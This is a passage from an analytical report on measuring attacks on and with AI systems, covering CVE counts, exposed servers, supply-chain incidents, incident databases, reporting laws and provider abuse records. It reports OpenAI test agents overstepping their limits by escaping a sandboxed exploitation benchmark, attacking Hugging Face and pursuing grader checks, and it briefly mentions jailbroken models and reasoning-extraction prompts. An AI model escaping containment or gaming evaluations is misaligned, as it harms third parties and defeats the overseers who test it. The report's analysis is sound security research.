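Most of the flaws are ordinary ones, such as weak access control, faulty login checks and injection. An attack through one of them would usually count as an attack on AI only under the broad rule. Flaws with one CVE record each can also differ greatly in importance. One OpenClaw flaw let an attacker build a link that made the program send its access token to the attacker's server. A flaw in Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, let people with read-only access pin and unpin messages.

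### Other companies' totals

Other companies define AI software differently. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, from August 2026, covers only the products that Expel tracks.

| Source | Period | Flaws | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Second quarter of 2026 | 935 | Products with AI as a feature or as their main function |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | 2,130 | Eight categories, from agents to graphics-chip drivers |
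| Expel | All flaws tracked by August 2026 | Over 1,250 | Products from 50 AI vendors |

Trend Micro's total for 2025 averages more than 530 flaws a quarter, while Kaspersky's figure for the last quarter of that year was about 94. Hardware flaws probably explain much of the gap. Just over half of the flaws in Trend Micro's data since 2018 concern graphics chips and other AI hardware, including the drivers that make the chips work, which many people use for gaming.

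Measured growth also depends on which products count as AI. In the same data, flaws in AI hardware rose by 22% in 2025, those in language-model tools by 80%, and those in agents by 255%, from 74 to 263. A company that leaves out hardware will therefore report faster growth.

### Why recorded flaws multiply

The number of recorded flaws can rise because people search for them more thoroughly. According to Girnus and colleagues, recorded AI flaws rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, and severe ones from 20 to 125, because Google systematically audited TensorFlow, its machine learning library. They call the spike artificial, although the counts didn't fall afterwards. In 2022, 569 flaws were recorded, 134 of them severe.

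The flaws may also be much older than their records. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers 890 known flaws in the software packages that 52 open language models depend on. Half had gone undisclosed for more than 56 months. A flaw that enters the count in 2026 could easily date from 2021, so a rise in records doesn't show that AI software has become less secure.

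Some of the rise Kaspersky reported reflects a surge in records for all software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review of AI in vulnerability research, counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, 2.3 times as many as in the same months of 2025. Among records that name a finder, the number of different finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups with no earlier credit. AI tools presumably make it easier to start looking for flaws.

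The general surge can't account for all of a tenfold rise in two quarters. Even if records for all software had doubled in that time, the same growth would have raised Kaspersky's count only from 94 to 188. The rest must come from things particular to AI software, such as new products, closer scrutiny or a change in what Kaspersky includes. New products matter, as OpenClaw shows, and so does scrutiny. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for AI infrastructure, and Girnus and colleagues expect more discoveries to follow, as happened when the contest added other kinds of product. Kaspersky's figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

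### Bugs that AI finds

"AI vulnerability" can also mean a flaw that an AI system found in any software. Lbath and colleagues estimate that the number of CVE records crediting a system based on a language model with the discovery grew by a factor of 8.8 per year between July 2025 and September 2026 (95% interval 5.3 to 14.8). There were 268 such records in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026.

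This growth rate is similar to Kaspersky's tenfold rise, but it covers bugs found by AI agents, such as one in the Linux kernel. Kaspersky's figure covers bugs in AI agents, including those found by people. A bug that an AI agent finds in OpenClaw, itself an AI agent, belongs to both groups.

Records that credit an AI system made up 2.4% to 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026. Lbath and colleagues treat this as a minimum for AI's share of discoveries, since most records name no tool. The share stayed almost level while the total rose sharply, so credited AI discoveries grew at about the same pace as other records. AI may also have driven much of the uncredited growth, or something else may have driven both.

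Flaws found by AI don't seem especially likely to be used in attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI. That is 1.3%, close to VulnCheck's rate for flaws in general.

### Servers open to the internet

Exposure means the number of AI systems an attacker could reach. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the search engine Censys found AI-related software at 164,088 internet addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63% in nine months. By comparison, exposed industrial control systems rose about 4% in two and a half years.

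The AI count covers 44 products, but n8n alone accounts for 113,926 of the servers. Like the workflow tool Kestra, n8n can automate work of any kind, so some of those servers may not run any AI.

OpenClaw may explain most of the increase. Its first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026, and by 7 April Censys could see 85,478 exposed panels. If the July total includes OpenClaw, and OpenClaw still had that many exposed panels then, the combined count for the other products grew by only 11%.

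An exposed server isn't necessarily easy to break into, because it may require a password and have no known flaws. But among the n8n servers that reveal their version, 76% run a version with at least one flaw that has a severity score of 9.0 or higher. Attackers would have good reason to target these servers, because n8n stores the passwords and keys for the services it connects.

#### Cumulative and simultaneous counts

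Some counts of exposed servers are much larger because they include every server seen over a long period. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, found 175,000 servers running Ollama over 293 days. Although Ollama is only one program, that is more than the 164,088 addresses Censys counted for all 44 AI products in October 2025.

Both figures can be right. The 175,000 is a cumulative count, which includes a server even if it was online for a single day. Censys's figures appear to be simultaneous counts, which include only the servers visible at about the same time. Suppose 100 servers are always online, but each week ten shut down and ten new ones replace them. A simultaneous count gives 100 in any week, while a cumulative count reaches 610 after a year, even though the number online hasn't grown. A cumulative count could also include the same home computer several times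 if its internet address changes.

SentinelLABS found that a persistent core of 23,000 servers produced most of the activity. The project recorded 7.23 million server sightings, or nearly 25,000 a day. If it recorded each visible server once a day, only about a seventh of the 175,000 servers were online on an average day.

An attacker who scans the internet today can reach only the servers online today, so the number of servers online at once (the simultaneous count) is the better measure of exposure and the natural denominator for attacks per server. The cumulative count, which includes servers that have since gone offline, helps estimate how many were ever at risk. Measuring growth requires two counts of the same kind, covering the same products and made with the same scanning method.

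### Flaws that attackers have used

The most direct evidence connecting software flaws to attacks is the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA adds a flaw when it has reliable evidence that somebody has used it in an attack. It doesn't publish a total for AI products, but counting individual entries gives a minimum number of exploited flaws in them.

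*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) shows six flaws in Langflow, a tool for building agents, on CISA's list by late August 2026. The list also includes at least three flaws in LiteLLM, which passes requests to model providers. Paganini (2026) reported the first in May, in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, and thenote.app's *CISA Adds Two Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to Catalog* includes another. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers additions on 2 September that include flaws in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette, a general web framework. Langflow and LiteLLM together have at least nine flaws on the list, and counting Kestra as an AI product brings the total to at least ten.

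CISA listed one of those nine in 2025 and eight in 2026. Langflow and LiteLLM stand out because attackers exploited them in 2026, so this increase doesn't establish rapid growth across AI products. A fair comparison would include every AI product in both years, including any that attackers exploited only in 2025.

CISA's list is also incomplete and sometimes late. Reiter and colleagues at VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on twelve Langflow flaws, but CISA listed only six. CISA added one of those six flaws five months after VulnCheck had recorded its exploitation. VulnCheck's own list, which covers all software, has 495 flaws that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Of these, 28 (6%) were in AI products. VulnCheck describes this as an increase but gives no earlier figure. Its AI category includes n8n, so this count also depends on a broad definition of AI products.

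Expel reports "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of AI flaws, or about 50 flaws. That evidence includes published demonstrations and scores that predict the chance of an attack, so the share of flaws that attackers have used is probably lower. For one flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the evidence in Expel's table is a demonstration on GitHub.

Across all software, exploited flaws are increasing much more slowly than recorded ones. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws grew by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while CVE records grew by 45%. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that severe CVE records doubled in a year while newly exploited flaws held at about 40 a quarter. AhnLab's *Attack Technique Trend Report for Q2 2026* (2026) gives a larger increase for additions to CISA's list, about 27% in a year. A tenfold rise in recorded AI flaws is therefore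 no reason to expect attacks to rise as much, though the gap may narrow because some flaws recorded in 2026 will be exploited later.

Even a complete list of exploited flaws would count each flaw once, whether attackers used it on one server or ten thousand. It would also leave out attacks that need no software flaw, such as those that use a stolen model key or an Ollama server without a password.

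VulnCheck ran real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys and recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on them through three flaws, two of which weren't on CISA's list. One intruder installed a program to collect passwords and keys. Another got in through a flaw that CISA had listed in May 2025, mined cryptocurrency and then scanned for more targets. Attackers can keep using an old flaw for as long as people leave servers unpatched, so the number of attacks can grow without any new entries on the list.

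## Incident reports and public incident databases

A list of exploited flaws shows that someone used a flaw in an attack, but usually not who the victim was, what the attacker took or why. An incident report, in which the victim or an investigator describes one attack, can include all of this. Four cases from 2026 show how detailed these reports can be and how many different numbers can come from a single attack.

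### The Mastra packages

Mastra is a free framework for building AI applications. On 17 June 2026, attackers used a hijacked account to publish new versions of more than a hundred Mastra packages, each of which installed a malicious program disguised as a popular tool for handling dates. SiliconANGLE reports that the attackers had approached a Mastra employee on LinkedIn, moved to a video call and persuaded the employee to click a malicious link.

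The program checked browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallets, copied the browsing history and let the attackers send further commands, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike blames the same attack on a group it calls Stardust Chollima, whose activity overlaps with Sapphire Sleet's.

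The attack meets the broad rule because Mastra is part of the AI pipeline. But the attackers may have chosen Mastra for its users' wallets rather than its role in AI. The same group had already compromised Axios, a general-purpose package with no particular connection to AI. CrowdStrike dates the Axios attack to March and Microsoft dates it to April, so the two companies would put it in different quarters.

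Sources also disagree on the size of the Mastra attack. Wiz counted 116 packages, CrowdStrike at least 131 and Microsoft more than 140, while *144 Mastra npm Packages Compromised via Hijacked Contributor Account* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports up to 144. These figures count compromised packages, not victims. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) puts the packages' combined downloads at more than 1.1 million a week, but that is their normal traffic. It includes repeated downloads by automated systems, and the malicious versions were online for less than a week.

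### From Trivy to LiteLLM and Mercor

Trivy is a free scanner that checks software for security flaws. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a new version, so it often runs on machines that hold passwords and access keys. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers first got into the Trivy project in late February. The Trivy team replaced the project's credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and altered the build step that runs it, so that it stole keys before scanning. The scan still worked, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

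Five days later, on 24 March, the campaign reached LiteLLM, an AI product that used Trivy in its build process. Someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and cloud keys. LiteLLM's developers believe the compromise began with Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports about three hours. Snyk also reports that LiteLLM usually has 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, there would be about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours, though many of these would have been older, safe versions.

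One known victim is Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hackers took about four terabytes of data, a figure based on court filings and the hackers' claims. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

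The malware contained the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua Security warns that this could be a false trail, but considers TeamPCP a plausible culprit because the group's earlier tools were similar. The security company Forcepoint blames TeamPCP for the Trivy compromise, while CrowdStrike attributes it to a group it calls Altered Spider. Reports about Mercor name a third group, Lapsus$, because it claimed the breach. Someone who counted attacks by group name could therefore count this campaign two or three times.

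Whether the campaign was an attack on AI depends on which break-in the count starts from. The first break-in, at Trivy, doesn't qualify even under the broad rule because Trivy isn't an AI product, but the compromise of LiteLLM does.

LiteLLM's developers have since reported a second attack, on 21 October, in which an attacker got the project's release system to build, sign and publish a malicious version despite the defences added after March (LiteLLM, 2026). They also describe a separate campaign in May that poisoned more than 170 packages, including one for using models from the AI company Mistral.

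### A burst of requests from a stolen cloud account

The LLMjacking case from May 2026 is much less well documented. The attacker took over an identity in a company's cloud account, gave it administrator rights and filled in the form the cloud provider requires for access to AI models. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's limits slowed them down.

CrowdStrike describes the harm as "large-scale financial and operational impact" but doesn't name the victim or say how much money it lost. The case shows that thieves can use stolen model access on a very large scale, but outsiders have only CrowdStrike's account.

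If the attacker had to use the form to request access, the victim may not have been using those models. That would mean companies that haven't adopted AI can be victims of LLMjacking, which makes it harder to say how many companies are at risk.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems through the software that processes datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models and did not know at the time who was responsible.

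OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and searched for the answers. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), supports this explanation. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test.

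OpenAI could read the agents' written reasoning, which gave it unusually good evidence of their motive. It found that many had obtained the correct answer days earlier but kept attacking because they thought the grading program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face's data-processing system is part of the AI pipeline, so this was an attack on an AI system under the broad rule. It is harder to classify as an attack using AI, because no human directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, which makes the AI the attacker rather than a tool. A count of attacks using AI will probably include the case, but a count of criminals using AI should leave it out.

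### One attack, many possible counts

All four cases can be counted in several ways.

| Case | As attacks | As technical units | As those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastra | 1 | 116 to 144 packages | Unknown |
| Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor | 1 campaign or 3 break-ins | 2 malicious versions of LiteLLM | "Thousands" of companies, and possibly over 40,000 people at Mercor alone |
| LLMjacking in May | 1 | Nearly 200,000 requests | Apparently 1 company |
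| Hugging Face | 1 | About 17,600 recorded actions | Hugging Face, OpenAI and a customer of the cloud company Modal |

The Hugging Face case could also be counted by agents or by clusters of actions. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters.

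These numbers can't be added up, even if each is accurate, because they count different things. A company that combined 131 packages, two versions of LiteLLM, 200,000 requests and 17,600 actions could report almost 218,000 "malicious AI events". About 92% of them would come from two minutes of one attack. If the next year brought no such burst of requests, the total could fall sharply even if the number of attacks doubled from four to eight.

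Counting attacks is usually the best way to measure growth, but it requires a rule for how to count campaigns such as the one that began with Trivy. The number of people or companies affected is a better measure of harm, but investigators often don't know it.

### How incidents get into the databases

Public databases of AI incidents collect cases from many sources, so they could be used to count attacks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs one based on news articles. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then selects the events that involve AI. Its entries include summaries and explanations labelled as AI-generated.

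This grouping can split one attack into many entries. At least ten entries dated between 20 July and 6 September 2026 mention the Hugging Face intrusion. The earliest, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dates from before OpenAI's announcement. The next day's news produced the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Later entries add new details or other cases. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) adds incidents involving models from Meta and Anthropic, and its *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) adds the takeover of a programming site. The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) seems to describe the same intrusion but attributes it to a trial of a new mode for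 OpenAI's coding tool.

Some entries also wrongly merge separate events. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) covers both the breach at Mercor and a leak of Anthropic source code that the entry describes as not a hack. Because the monitor splits some events and merges others, dividing its totals by a fixed number wouldn't correct them.

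Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. It has a single incident for the Hugging Face affair, with dated notes that run from the intrusion to a technical reconstruction published on 25 September. The editors inferred the incident's date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's first disclosure, but the company's later timeline begins on 9 July. The difference hardly matters for a yearly count. Grouping reports by incident makes this database far better suited to counting attacks, though its totals still depend on what people submit and how much time the editors have.

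MITRE's case studies illustrate the techniques in its ATLAS catalogue. They include both real incidents and exercises in which researchers attacked a system to show it was possible. A count of case studies would therefore mix the two, although MITRE labels which is which. MITRE also chooses cases partly for what they teach, so it is less likely to include a tenth example of the same attack than the first example of a new one.

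#### The share that concerns attacks on AI

OECD entries have labels for the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, among other things. None of the labels on the LiteLLM entry shows whether the AI system was the target. Two of them, "digital security" and "robustness", also appear on entries about attackers who use AI. To find the share of attacks on AI systems, someone would have to read and classify the entries.

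Many incidents in the AI Incident Database carry labels from an MIT taxonomy that separates attacks on AI systems from cyberattacks that use AI. Attacks on AI are probably a small minority of its incidents, since the database covers every kind of harm involving AI, from deepfake scams to crashes of self-driving cars. They make up most of the ATLAS case studies, because ATLAS mainly catalogues attacks on AI. These shares depend on what each organisation chose to collect, so they don't show how common the attacks are.

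The OECD's definition of an incident also fits attacks on AI poorly. It requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm, but in an attack on AI the system may only be the target. For example, if a criminal mines cryptocurrency on an AI server, the AI didn't cause the harm, so a strict reading would exclude the case.

#### Yearly totals and press coverage

The OECD monitor's yearly totals mainly track press coverage, since the monitor omits attacks that no newspaper reports and can list an attack many times if it stays in the news. Suppose 20 attacks each produce one entry in the first year. The second year also has 20 attacks, but one gets as much attention as the Hugging Face intrusion and produces ten entries. The total rises from 20 to 29 (45%), even though the number of attacks is the same.

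The OECD's paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, one of them cyberattacks, and describes changes in each theme's share of the coverage. That is a sensible use of the data, but a theme's share can rise because the press is covering the others less. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate method for incidents before November 2024, so a comparison between 2023 and 2025 could partly measure the change of method.

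The AI Incident Database should count a hundred articles about one attack as one incident, so its totals depend less on the volume of coverage. But many of the submitted reports are news articles, so the totals can also rise when journalists take more interest in AI.

### A security report logged as an incident

CrowdStrike published its threat hunting report on 3 August 2026. The OECD monitor logged the report as an AI incident, under the title *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems*. According to the AI-generated explanation, the report fits the definition of an incident because it describes malicious uses of AI that can lead to harm.

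The entry records the publication of a report, not an attack. The report summarises a year of intrusions, so this one entry covers many events, most of which have nothing to do with AI systems. The report also covers the poisoning of the Mastra packages, which would be counted twice if the monitor has a separate entry for that attack. The entry is also misdated, because it is from August and the intrusions happened between July 2025 and June 2026. If security companies publish more reports about AI next year, the monitor could record more incidents even if attacks become rarer.

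The entry's summary also wrongly lists poisoning AI frameworks among the things that attackers "use AI" to do. CrowdStrike said in its press release that North Korean attackers had poisoned Mastra's packages, but not that they had used AI to do it. The summary therefore turns an attack on an AI system into an attack using AI, and anyone who sorts the database by its summaries will repeat the mistake.

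### What reporting laws will add

Databases built on news and voluntary reports miss incidents that victims don't disclose. Laws that require companies to report incidents could reveal some of these, but the new AI laws cover very few of the attacks described here.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

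- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

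Only the first is clearly an attack on an AI system. Even stealing the parameters of one of the world's most capable models would not trigger the duty unless someone was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Its definition of these incidents closely follows California's, so the reports will cover much the same events but arrive sooner than under California's law.

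The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants, must also report them once the Act's rules for those systems apply. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including theft of the parameters, within five days.

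The table shows how these rules would probably apply.

| Attack | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's parameters and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, for developers that follow the code |
| A developer's own agents evade its controls and break into another company | Possibly, as deception of the developer | Probably, for developers that follow the code |
| A poisoned AI package steals keys from thousands of companies | No | Usually not |
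| A thief runs up a bill on a company's stolen model access | No | No |
| A planted document makes an assistant leak customer records | No | Possibly, if the assistant is part of a high-risk system |

The second row resembles the Hugging Face case. The duty to report would fall on OpenAI, which developed the agents, and not on Hugging Face, the victim. A state agency would learn about the attack because a model had misbehaved. If a human criminal had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, neither state's law would require a report unless the attack caused one of the listed harms.

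Ordinary data-breach laws will cover some of the remaining incidents, such as Mercor's loss of personal records. These laws generally don't require a company to state whether the attacker got in through an AI product, so officials could learn about many attacks on AI systems without being able to count them.

Unlike the databases, the AI laws apply a fixed definition every year to a small, known group of companies. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary. The definition is so narrow that the numbers will probably be very small. A rise from one incident to three would be worth investigating, but it would be almost no help in estimating how often criminals steal model keys or poison AI packages.

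## Records AI companies keep of abuse on their platforms

The new laws will produce few reports, but some AI developers already publish findings from their own records. The company that runs a chatbot (the provider) can read attackers' conversations with it, which security companies rarely see.

An AI provider often can't see what abusers do after they use its model. Google sometimes can, because it runs the Gemini models and also employs investigators who track hacking groups. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a group called UNC6418 had used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and had soon afterwards targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. In another case, a Chinese group used Gemini to collect information on people in Pakistan, and Google could establish only that the group later pursued similar targets there.

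Such conversations are the most direct evidence that attackers use AI. They are much less informative about attacks on AI systems, unless the target is the provider's own model.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

The best-known figures of this kind come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic shared data with the telecommunications company Verizon for the *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly study of data breaches. The data cover 793 "threat actors" that Anthropic sanctioned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor sought help with about 15 of the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic rated less than 1% of the actors, or at most seven, as high or critical risk.

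On 3 June, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published a longer analysis that added another month of data. It covers 832 accounts, with a median of 16 techniques. It reports that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. It doesn't repeat the figure of under 1%, but the two findings are compatible if nearly all of the rise came from accounts moving from low to medium.

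Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from those that Anthropic banned for hacking because their records were detailed enough to match to ATT&CK techniques. This probably favours busy accounts, since someone who asked for one phishing email before being caught would leave little to analyse. The typical banned user may therefore have sought help with far fewer than 15 techniques.

The number of techniques an attacker uses is also a poor guide to how dangerous they are. The account with the highest possible risk score used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It belonged to a group that broke into government targets in several countries. The group stood out because it had Claude carry out much of the operation with little human direction, which ATT&CK doesn't list as a technique. The case also makes the "under 1%" figure less reassuring, because that figure is a share of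 accounts and one account can do most of the harm.

#### Attackers missing from the data

Anthropic can't ban users it doesn't detect, and it has no record of people who use only other companies' models or run an open model on their own computer. Skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding detection and more able to run their own models, so the true share of high-risk attackers could be well above 1%.

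Some criminals also use a provider's model through another service. Google describes Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. A provider that found the service's account might see only one customer, even if many criminals were paying to use the service.

### Do attackers gain new abilities?

Verizon used the Anthropic data to test whether AI lets attackers do things that few could do before. MITRE lists known malware and hacking tools along with the techniques each one uses. For every technique in the Anthropic data, Verizon counted how many of these programs already used it. The median was 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques appeared in no more than one of the programs. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

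Its own breach data support this. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a network that attackers sought help with, but the share of incidents that began with phishing has barely changed in several years. This is decent evidence that AI hasn't made phishing much more successful than other ways in. The number of successful phishing attacks could still have risen if the total number of incidents grew.

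Verizon acknowledges that the rarity test couldn't identify a completely new technique as new, because Anthropic sorted everything into existing ATT&CK techniques. The findings may also be out of date. Verizon's 19 May announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), notes that the report uses 2025 data from before the latest advances in frontier models.

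Google's assessments changed during the same year. On 12 February, its researchers wrote that they had not yet seen state hackers or propaganda groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password.

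Google's researchers inferred from that exploit's code that the attacker had used AI, because the code had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google didn't learn about the exploit from its chatbot records, and it doesn't think the attacker used Gemini. Even a very large provider has to rely on indirect evidence when an attacker uses someone else's model.

The next report came out on 8 September. According to CyberInsider, it draws on investigations of break-ins, Google's tracking of hacking groups, and activity detected by the defences on Google's platforms. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes the report's main example, in which TeamPCP used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. By 16 November, Google Threat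 Intelligence Group was describing a growing move from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems.

These reports mostly describe individual cases. They are good evidence that attackers can now do something they apparently couldn't do a year earlier, but they don't show how many attackers do it. They contradict Verizon less than they seem to, because stealing credentials is a well-known technique and TeamPCP's campaign was remarkable for its speed.

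The Anthropic and Verizon figures don't measure attacks on AI systems, because an attacker who asks Claude for malware could use it against any organization, not just an AI company.

### Counts of model extraction

In model extraction, the provider is the target and has the best record of the attack. Providers count extraction as an attack, although that classification is disputed.

Google reported in February that it saw no "direct attacks" on frontier models in 2025 by the state hacking groups and propaganda groups it tracks. It did see frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world. Google evidently doesn't count jailbreaks as direct attacks, because the same report describes a Chinese state group that posed as a security researcher to get Gemini's help.

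Google describes only one campaign in detail, which involved more than 100,000 prompts. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and the attackers tried to make it reveal the full version by insisting that the reasoning be in the user's language. Google thinks they wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google also reports that extraction increased over the year, but the 100,000 figure isn't evidence of an increase because it covers a single campaign.

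The US government has published much larger but vaguer numbers. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory about Chinese companies that distil American models. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

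The total covers almost two years, six companies and several providers' models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It isn't broken down by year, so it can't show growth. It also isn't comparable with Google's 100,000 prompts, which come from one campaign against one provider.

The number of companies accused doesn't measure growth either. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had blamed Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, for large-scale distillation. By October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). More labs may have started copying Claude, or Anthropic may have identified labs that were already doing it.

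Some of this activity began long before the accusations. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. A count based on publication dates would show a surge in 2026, when companies and governments disclosed campaigns that had begun earlier.

#### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones. The spokesperson said the accusations were groundless and that calling the practice an attack was a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

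The American side partly agrees about the technique. The advisory calls distillation legitimate and useful, and Google sells a service for it. Google objects to distillation from Gemini without permission, which breaks its terms of service. The advisory likewise emphasises that the Chinese companies broke providers' terms and got around their geographic restrictions.

The reply therefore doesn't answer the accusation that these companies disguised their requests to get access they weren't allowed. But it does identify a problem with the counts, because if an attack is defined as use the provider doesn't permit, the provider can change the number of attacks by rewriting its terms. A provider that forbids all training on its model's answers will count more attacks than one that forbids only training competing models, even if their customers behave identically.

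### How enforcement changes the figures

A provider's count of abuse depends on how much abuse there is and how hard the provider looks for it. As with security companies' figures, the count can rise just because detection improves.

Bans can also lead attackers to open new accounts, which adds to the number of accounts to ban. Google reports that a Chinese group tried to use a script to automatically register premium AI accounts, get past the identity checks and immediately cancel the subscriptions. Another group had tools for pooling accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In this invented example, 100 attackers are active in both years, but in the second year the provider detects more of them, and those it bans keep returning with new accounts.

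| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers using the service | 100 | 100 |
| Attackers the provider detects | 30 | 50 |
| Accounts banned per detected attacker | 1 | 3 |
| **Published number of banned accounts** | **30** | **150** |

Verizon calls the 793 in its data "unique threat actors", while Guru and colleagues describe their 832 as accounts. How closely either figure matches the number of attackers depends on how well Anthropic can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. If each attacker used five accounts instead of one and Anthropic could not link them, the published number would rise fivefold with no change in the number of attackers.

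The difference between those two totals also shows how much a count depends on the provider's investigations. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of data, which averaged 72 accounts a month. If the longer study covered the same 11 months plus one more, the extra month added only 39 accounts. This is very weak evidence that abuse fell by almost half, because Anthropic may have had less time to investigate and document the latest accounts.

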